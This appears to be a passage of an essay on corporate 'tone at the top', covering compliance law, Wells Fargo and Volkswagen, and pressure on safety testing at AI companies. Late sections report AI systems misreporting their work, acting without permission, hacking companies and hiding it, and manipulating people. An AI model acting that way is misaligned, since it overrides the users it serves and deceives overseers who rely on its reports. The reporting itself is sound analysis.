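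The commission wanted senior managers to identify what could lead to fraud in their company, assess the risk and design controls against it. It also wanted them to enforce a written code of conduct and protect employees who complained. Each year the audit committee would review how managers monitored compliance with the code. A committee could do this by reading documents, without asking any employee whether the code affected decisions.

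### From accounting advice to sentencing rule

The five associations stayed together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, or COSO. In 1992 they published a framework for companies' internal controls that took up the recommendations on tone, according to Financier Worldwide's *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations returns to its fraud roots*. COSO makes the board and senior management responsible for establishing the tone, and managers at each level for reinforcing it. An assessor looks at standards of conduct, reporting lines, and how the company hires and rewards people. A 2013 revision added that companies should consider whether they put excessive pressure on staff. An assessor applying this at Wells Fargo could have asked why the Community Bank's leaders set goals they expected half the regions to miss.

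Congress turned parts of this advice into law with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Chief executives and finance directors must personally certify their companies' financial reports. Companies must disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers, and audit committees must provide a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. Managers assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also assesses these controls and must judge whether top managers' integrity and management style support them.

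Because the act focuses on financial reporting, a bank could mistreat many customers and still pass an audit of that reporting. KPMG, Wells Fargo's auditor, told senators in 2016 that it had known of improper sales practices since 2013, but that not every illegal act has a meaningful effect on a company's accounts. The improper fees were tiny compared with the bank's profits.

The act also led to a change in how American judges sentence companies. Since 1991 judges had been able to reduce the fine of a company with an effective compliance programme. In 2004 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, moved its criteria for such programmes from the commentary into a separate guideline, as Jackson and Grilli recount. The commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2008) sets out the new requirement to "promote an organizational culture that encourages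 ethical conduct". The board must understand and oversee the programme, and senior managers must make sure it is effective.

The judge sets a fine by multiplying a base amount according to a "culpability score". With a base of $100 million and a score of five, the fine ranges from $100 million to $200 million. An effective compliance programme takes three points off the score, which lowers the range to between $40 million and $80 million. But a company usually loses this reduction if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. In a review published in 2022, the Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over about three decades had received the reduction. Prosecutors may not charge many companies with good programmes, so a programme's main value comes earlier, when prosecutors decide how to handle the case.

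### What prosecutors ask

The Justice Department first published its guidance for judging compliance programmes in 2017, according to *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024). Prosecutors use the guidance when deciding whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor.

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors under the heading "Conduct at the Top". Prosecutors ask how senior leaders have encouraged or discouraged compliance by what they said and did, whether managers accepted greater risks of lawbreaking to raise revenue, and whether anyone obstructed the compliance staff. They also ask whether middle managers reinforced the leaders' standards. An earlier version of the guidance included a question under the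 same heading about how the company monitored its senior leaders' behaviour, but the 2024 list does not.

The most useful question for cases like Wells Fargo, which comes later in a passage on pay, is whether the company has checked that its commercial targets "are achievable if the business operates within a compliant and ethical manner". Other questions can also be answered from records, such as whether the company has ever stopped a deal because compliance staff objected, whether it has refused them money, and whether it has tested if employees know about the reporting hotline and feel comfortable using it. Inventing a cancelled deal is much harder for a leader than producing a speech about integrity for prosecutors.

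Prosecutors also judge the executives who present the compliance programme to them. In *Assistant Attorney General Kenneth Polite Jr. Delivers Remarks*, Polite, then head of the department's Criminal Division, said prosecutors preferred to hear from the chief compliance officer instead of getting a "check-the-box" presentation from outside lawyers, and that other senior managers should take part. Hearing from executives directly may reveal one who knows nothing about the programme, but companies can rehearse for these meetings.

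The questions matter less if companies don't expect prosecution. In October 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had ended or reversed (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). But the official message to companies had not changed. At a conference that month, the head of the Criminal Division urged boards and executives to give compliance ample resources (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* likewise describes compliance programmes as central to how agencies decide on charges and penalties.

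A Justice Department policy announced in March 2026 gives leaders one good reason to want to hear about misconduct. Companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), and they can report only what they have discovered. But companies that also cooperate fully will not have to accept a monitor. A monitor who spends years inside a company, as Larry Thompson did at Volkswagen, is one of the few assessors who can compare what its leaders say with what they do.

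On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging companies that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence, which it calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal duties. Prosecutors will consider whether a company's leaders appear to understand and control the risks of AI. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable, but willful blindness remains relevant. A company also can't prove that its compliance programme works just by telling a system to "follow the law". The same reasoning could apply to a bank that tells its branches to obey the law and then sets goals they can't meet honestly.

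### What a paper review would have found

Both companies would have done well in a review of their compliance documents. Wells Fargo had a code of ethics, an ethics line, training on sales conduct and a record of dismissing employees who cheated. Volkswagen had employed outside lawyers as ombudsmen since 2006 and adopted a group-wide code of conduct in 2010. In September 2015, days before the scandal became public, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the leader of its industry, with high marks for its code of conduct and compliance. Volkswagen was removed from the indices the next month.

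Under the guidance, prosecutors should look for such a "paper program", one that exists in documents but does not work. The law firm Cravath says that even a code that covers all the key points is insufficient unless people understand, respect and follow it from the top down. A reviewer who compared these companies' documents with what managers did would have seen the difference.

| What to check | On paper | In practice |
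|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's sales goals | Values that began with the customer's needs | "50/50 plans", and more and more accounts that customers never funded |
| Reporting at Wells Fargo | An ethics line | A branch manager dismissed after she reported fake accounts |
| Reporting at Volkswagen | Ombudsmen and a code of conduct | Supervisors who told engineers to destroy a document explaining the software |

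The reviewer would have had a much easier job at Wells Fargo, where the figures were in daily reports, than at Volkswagen, where someone in the engine department would have had to talk.

### What employees say about their leaders

*Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (Treviño, Weaver and colleagues, 1999) surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. It asked what employees thought their company's ethics programme was for, and compared the answers with seven outcomes, including how much misconduct they saw, whether they would report it and whether they would give managers bad news.

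Programmes did best on these measures when employees thought they were based on shared values. Programmes that employees saw as mainly meant to detect and punish violations also helped, but less. When employees believed a programme existed to protect top management from blame, all the outcomes were worse. Fair treatment, freedom to discuss problems and leaders' attention to ethics mattered more than the programme's formal features. The survey therefore supports a link between leadership and the reporting of bad news, which laboratory experiments have not tested directly.

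Most employees rarely meet their chief executive, so any influence has to reach them through somebody else. Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues tested this in *How Low Does Ethical Leadership Flow?* (2009), which surveyed 904 employees and 195 managers in 195 departments. The survey covered how ethically top managers and immediate supervisors behaved, and how much misbehaviour and helpfulness there was in each department. Departments whose top managers were rated more ethical had less misbehaviour, but the link was indirect, through immediate supervisors' behaviour. That fits Wells Fargo's investigation files, where accusations rarely went above branch managers. But the survey mostly measured everyday misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence about organised fraud.

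This research found little evidence that a code of conduct by itself changes behavior. In *What's Wrong with the Treadway Commission Report?*, Brief, Dukerich and colleagues ran three studies in which executives and controllers responded to hypothetical situations where they could misstate a company's accounts. Many were willing to do so, and neither their personal values nor a code of conduct made a significant difference. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than a hundred studies of unethical choices at work and found that having a code had no detectable effect of its own, but enforcing one did. The Treadway Commission had called for enforcement too, but a reviewer can more easily check that a code exists.

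### Advertised values and executives' own conduct

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared what large American companies advertised with what their employees thought. About 85% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index described their culture on their websites, and 70% listed integrity or respect among their values. These claims were unrelated to how well the companies performed.

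They measured employees' views using surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Two of the survey statements were "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". Companies whose employees agreed more strongly with these statements were more profitable and had higher market values. When the agreement score was one standard deviation higher, a company's market value relative to its assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

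This is good evidence that employees know something about their leaders that a website doesn't reveal. However, the outcome was financial performance, not misconduct, and Wells Fargo was very profitable while its employees were faking accounts. The companies also chose to enter the ranking, which a company with miserable staff would be unlikely to do.

Two other papers measured misconduct itself. In *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015), Davidson, Dey and Smith compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with similar companies it had not. They searched public records for executives' past legal offences, including traffic violations, and for luxuries such as expensive cars, large boats and unusually costly houses. Chief executives and finance directors with past offences were more likely to commit fraud. Those with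 expensive tastes were not, but fraud by others in the company and honest accounting errors were both more common under chief executives with such tastes.

The finding about luxuries is the closer of the two to tone at the top, because the chief executive was not the one cheating. Davidson and colleagues attribute it to looser controls, and found that boards tended to monitor less closely while these chief executives were in charge. But owning a boat is a remote measure of tone, and the result doesn't show whether the chief executive set impossible targets or shouted at people who missed them.

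Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, studied chief executives who had probably enriched themselves by backdating stock options. These options let an executive buy shares at the price on the day they were granted, so falsely recording an earlier grant date, when the price was lower, makes them more valuable. The researchers identified suspects by grant dates that were too favourable to be luck. The suspects' companies were more likely to overstate their earnings, and misconduct became more common after a company hired a suspect from outside.

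### Moods, hiring and undetected fraud

When the same people describe both their leader and the misconduct around them, their mood can make the two appear linked. Somebody who has just missed a promotion may call the boss dishonest and remember more cheating by colleagues. The Treviño survey is vulnerable to this problem. Guiso and colleagues avoid it by taking performance from financial data, but a company's success may lead its employees to think well of its managers. Surveying staff first and counting misconduct over the following years would reduce both problems.

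Companies also choose their leaders. A board that tolerates corner-cutting may hire a chief executive with a record of it. The board's attitude would then explain both the appointment and the fraud. Biggerstaff and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem by comparing companies before and after they hired a chief executive from outside, but a board might choose one with such a record because it had already decided to take more risks.

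Company mergers provide a cleaner comparison because they give employees new colleagues whom they did not choose. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studied mergers between American firms of financial advisers. It found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a merger gave them a new colleague with a history of it. This supports the claim that misconduct spreads, and it can't be explained by dishonest advisers seeking each other out. But the influence came from colleagues, so it could spread in the same way under an honest chief executive.

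Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The researchers inferred from the extra frauds found that only about a third are normally detected, and that roughly a tenth of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year.

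Missing cases can distort a comparison in either direction. In this invented example, each row stands for 1,000 companies.

| Type of leader | Frauds committed | Share detected | Frauds in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal record | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Legal record, so regulators look harder | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Welcomes bad news | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Punishes bad news | 200 | 20% | 40 |

In the first two rows, a legal record appears to double the risk of fraud although it has no effect. In the last two, punishing bad news doubles the number of frauds, but the data show no difference because frightened employees keep quiet. Studies that rely on official cases could therefore overstate the risk from executives with legal records and miss the risk from those who punish bad news.

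### Criticism of the concept, and signs that can be measured

Tone at the top can be tested before a scandal, because a survey or test carried out then could turn out to predict nothing. The common objection that it can't be tested, because people infer a bad tone from the misconduct it is supposed to explain, is fair to most accounts written afterward. Wells Fargo's own auditors were satisfied with the tone in March 2016, and hardly anyone would have agreed by October, though the bank's leaders had barely changed.

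Other critics think the rule does harm. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and that companies could use them as window dressing and receive lighter treatment for it. William Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, warned that a company could spend just enough on compliance to shift blame onto its employees. Wells Fargo's dismissal of employees over several years is consistent with his warning.

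Defenders of compliance programmes accept much of this and propose better measurements. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School complained that companies count activities, such as how many employees have completed a course, without checking whether the activities change anyone's behaviour. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Soltes contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies with questions about reporting misconduct. Around a fifth had an obstacle that would have hindered a real report. Any company's board could commission the same test.

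The number of reports a hotline receives is harder to interpret. Carrie Tolstedt told bank examiners that a healthy culture produces more complaints, and some evidence supports her. Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from over 900 American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), and found that companies with more reports than similar ones later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. But a report helps only if somebody acts on it, so a board also needs to know how many complaints proved true, what managers changed and whether the people who complained still work there.

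Measurements like these become less reliable once managers' pay depends on them, as happened with Wells Fargo's customer satisfaction surveys. A manager whose bonus depends on a survey of ethical culture could pressure staff to give favorable answers. An outside firm could collect the answers and report them directly to the board, along with figures the manager doesn't control, such as the share of staff who met their targets and the number fired for missing them.

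## Targets, launch deadlines and staff accounts at AI companies

Leaders of AI companies often announce capability targets, meaning levels of AI performance they want to reach, usually by a certain date. They do so in livestreams, earnings calls and posts that their staff can follow, so what they asked for is usually clear.

### Dates for capabilities

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has set some of the most specific targets. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025). In September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). It described the intern as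 a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The automated researcher would set its own research questions.

OpenAI judged the result by its own metrics. It reported, for example, that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for every human workday. That figure measures the amount of AI work, not its quality, so staff could raise it just by running more agents. But a goal that a company sets and scores itself is unlikely to trap anyone as the American NOx limit trapped Volkswagen's engineers. If the model falls short, managers can accept a weaker AI intern without breaking the law.

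Leaders of the other large developers have made statements of the same general kind.

| Company | What its leaders said | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In February 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models that the "final race" to human-level AI had begun and that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount of work | Leaked memo |
| Meta | In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected an AI engineer as good as a mid-level human that year, and an assistant with more than a billion users | Public statement |
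| xAI | In July 2024 Elon Musk, the founder, promised the Grok 3 model by the end of the year | Public post |
| Anthropic | In March 2025 the company expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Submission to the US government |

Anthropic's statement is a forecast, and Zuckerberg's is partly one. Employees may treat a chief executive's forecast as a deadline, but a wrong forecast doesn't mean anyone failed at their job. Musk's promise was closer to a deadline, and xAI missed it by about seven weeks. When a model is late, the company can lose customers and its founder can be embarrassed, but the company can still release the model.

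### Emergency pushes

A rival's release can create a more urgent deadline than any published plan. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's management declared a "code red", *The New York Times* reported. The following month the newspaper described a leaked internal presentation about Google's response to ChatGPT. As part of that response, the company planned a "green lane" to speed up approval by the employees who checked whether its AI products were fair and ethical, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

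Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in a memo to staff after Google released Gemini 3, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT in areas such as speed, reliability and personalisation, and to put off other projects, including advertising. The memo is good evidence of competitive pressure from the top, but not of any cut in safety testing.

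### Shorter testing periods

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressed to finish a new testing procedure in about a week to meet the launch date. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, which summarises the report, quotes an anonymous source who said colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners, but accepted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

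Companies book venues before their products are finished, so the launch party proves little by itself. But an invitation sent before the tests are over can put implicit pressure on testers, because they can work out which result managers expect.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, went further in an August 2025 lawsuit, alleging that Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google and had personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If this is true, the pressure came from an explicit decision by the chief executive. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

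Similar complaints followed about later models. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate a new model, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with the earlier GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A tester with a week would probably have missed them. A former employee also objected that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

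OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automated tests can cover in a day what used to take people weeks, so he could have been right, but they are less helpful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

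The newspaper's witnesses were anonymous, but a later OpenAI memo supports what they said about the pace. In the 2026 memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that the demands on safety kept increasing, according to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. He was announcing a merger of the safety and research departments, whose new joint head would report to him. Heidecke was leaving.

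Chen presented the merger as good for safety. He wrote that safety staff would have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, The Next Web reported. The newsletter instead emphasized that the person in charge of safety now reports to the head of research. The arrangement resembles the one at Wells Fargo, where the Community Bank's risk officer reported to Carrie Tolstedt. Safety staff who work alongside the model's developers should hear about problems sooner, but they may find it harder to stop a launch their own boss wants.

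Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests. The company said that it had tested the model before release and considered the release experimental. The late publication does not show that Google tested too little.

### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

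Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so he was not a neutral witness, but reporting supports his complaint about computing power. OpenAI publicly promised his team a fifth of its computing power in 2023. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* found that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. AI researchers can do little without computing power, so they can learn more about their leaders' priorities from how the company allocates it than from a public pledge. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

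Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Kokotajlo could speak freely because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity.

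Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but not that he read it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and severe critic of OpenAI, does not give Altman's account that benefit of the doubt. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises, but Branwen maintains that by July 2025 it had still not given up a separate power to stop former staff from selling their equity.

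Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said they had seen a rushed safety test could have lost a large part of their wealth under these agreements. The lack of public complaints from that period is therefore poor evidence that staff had nothing to complain about.

In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter about the difficulty of warning the public. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and had created an anonymous hotline. Wells Fargo also had an ethics line, so the hotline's existence is little evidence of what happened to people who used it.

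A year later two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of concerns. It drew on legal complaints, social media posts, news reports and open letters, according to Fortune (2025). It is a useful guide to the complaints, but it should not count as additional evidence of events that others had already described.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

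Most of the people who complained in 2026 gave their names, unlike Volkswagen's former executives. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because he worked on making models more capable, he is a better witness to the companies' ambitions than to their safety tests.

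Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He was speaking for himself, not for the company. Even so, a manager who publishes such a damaging judgement of his employer's progress probably does not expect it to end his career there, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's leaders punish bad news.

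Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he said competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew wanted to do the right thing but felt trapped, because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He was about to join METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and he argued for more of this work.

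Coxon described much the same mood to *Time*, saying that colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Neither man described fear of a boss. An employee who thinks the race will continue whatever anyone does may stop raising objections even under a leader who welcomes them.

An earlier departure is weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned colleagues of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026), many commentators inferred that compromises on safety had driven him out.

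David Robinson criticized OpenAI's deadlines much more specifically. He had led transparency work on the safety team, and he explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October. He wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He called his former colleagues clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. He argued that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but that its models had become too capable for that approach. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He told National Public Radio that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech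 culture*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring of models in use, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The company did not dispute in that reply that it moved quickly from launch to launch.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They alleged that its stated reasons were pretexts and that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence does not show who is right.

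In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that they had been encouraged to draw on independent experts. They said former colleagues were now afraid to work in the same way because nobody knew which conduct might get them fired. Their praise for how OpenAI used to treat dissent deserves some trust, since ex-employees in a dispute with their employer have no obvious reason to offer it. They are less well placed to say how colleagues felt after the dismissals.

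Even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss the three, it might unintentionally make its staff less open with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the case. An employee who knew nothing else about the dismissals could decide that it was safer to share less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining exactly which rule the three had broken, though that might mean disclosing private information about them.

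On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that safety work sometimes conflicted with the companies' "main goal of making the next model easier to ship". He granted that staff had real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. He noted that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slowdown, but he thought they did not act like leaders who believed they had a choice.

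Bengio does not work at these companies, so his letter is not first-hand evidence of pressure inside them, and he relied partly on Coxon's testimony. He also invited readers to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Still, he identified a real difficulty for employees. If a chief executive publicly calls for a slowdown but keeps a target date for automating AI research, staff have to guess which will take priority when a launch is near.

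### Releases that leaders stopped or delayed

In late September 2026, OpenAI's leaders cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers objected. In internal tests, the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

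Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training its most advanced models the week before, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that bad news could reach OpenAI's leaders and change what they did. By contrast, Supervisor B at Volkswagen heard a clear warning in 2006 and told the engineers to carry on.

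OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be careful that month. Over the summer its agents had hacked into companies and tried to hide what they had done. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement, and another risky release could have harmed the company badly. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The decision does not show what OpenAI would have done with the same test results in a quieter month, or with a rival about to launch.

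AI companies have delayed models for safety testing before. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to do more safety testing and partly because it feared setting off a race. ChatGPT's release that November started one anyway. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI could not have recalled the model once people had copied it, so it had more reason than usual to delay.

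Companies have also published bad news about their own models. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic judged the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work to be very low but not negligible. In 2026 it published an assessment of incidents in which its models had manipulated people on the internet. OpenAI's record that year was more mixed. According to Fortune, evidence emerged in early September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose this.

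### Whether anyone falsified safety results

Nothing in these documents or witness accounts shows that staff at an AI company falsified a safety result to meet a target or a launch date. The targets, the deadlines and the complaints about them are well documented, and the leaked Google presentation and Chen's memo add evidence of faster reviews and releases. Leike, Coxon, Benton and Robinson complained about priorities, speed and care, and the anonymous testers about having too little time. A tester who runs out of time can still honestly report that a test is incomplete, and managers can launch anyway.

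The closest case to a falsified result comes from Google. In April 2023 *The New York Times* reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. According to people familiar with the process, the director of their group removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. The director replied that the decision to release was not the reviewers' to make, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks they had missed. If the reviewers' side is right, the episode differs from inventing a test result but resembles the removal of the 1% dismissal figure from the paper for Wells Fargo's board, because the people above received a milder warning than their staff had written.

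Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast that chief executive Sam Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said this made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI's new chairman replied that a law firm's review had found that product safety concerns did not cause the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. The review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders cannot check what it found about Toner's claim.

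People who had falsified a result would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the Volkswagen engineers kept their secret for almost nine years. Staff who resigned could reveal such a fraud in their letters only if they had seen it. Coxon did not work on safety tests. Robinson and the three dismissed researchers were much closer to the tests, so their silence about fraud is stronger evidence against it, though none of them could have seen every test.

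## How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Nobody has shown that staff at an AI company faked a safety result, but AI company staff may work under the conditions that led to cheating at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. The table compares those conditions and treats the large AI developers as a group, although these companies differ.

| | Volkswagen | Wells Fargo | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
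| Could staff meet the target within the rules? | Not at the planned price and convenience | Most could not | Usually, by launching later or accepting a weaker model |
| Could they game the measure? | Yes, with software that recognised the test | Yes, with fake accounts | Yes, by tuning a model to a test or submitting a special version |
| Who ran the test? | The carmaker and regulators, using a published procedure | The bank counted its own sales | Mostly the developer |
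| Could outsiders check? | Yes, by driving a car with instruments on board | Customers could check only their own accounts | Anyone can test a released model, but only invited evaluators can test an internal one |
| What did honest failure cost? | A dearer car or a late start in America | A lost bonus or job, and a weaker cross-selling figure | A late launch and customers lost to a rival |
| Was the rule legally binding? | Yes, with a numerical limit | Yes, since forging signatures was illegal | Partly, since developers mostly set their own safety limits |

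AI companies differ most from Volkswagen and Wells Fargo in whether staff can meet their targets honestly, because missing a forecast isn't illegal. Staff can still face an impossible demand when a launch date leaves too little time for safety tests. But no law sets a minimum length for those tests, so managers can shorten them without asking anyone to lie.

### Meta's Llama 4 scores

The closest documented case of an AI company gaming a measure involves LMArena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Its users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. A few days later LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy and said Meta had interpreted the rules differently from how LMArena expected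 (Ferrara 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

Critics also accused Meta of training its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this. He blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' trouble reproducing Meta's results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

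Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* when he left to launch a startup that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His admission covers more than the one leaderboard, but it doesn't confirm that Meta trained on the test questions. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened. He also had little reason to protect his colleagues, since he was leaving after Meta had made him report to Alexandr Wang, the head of its new AI lab.

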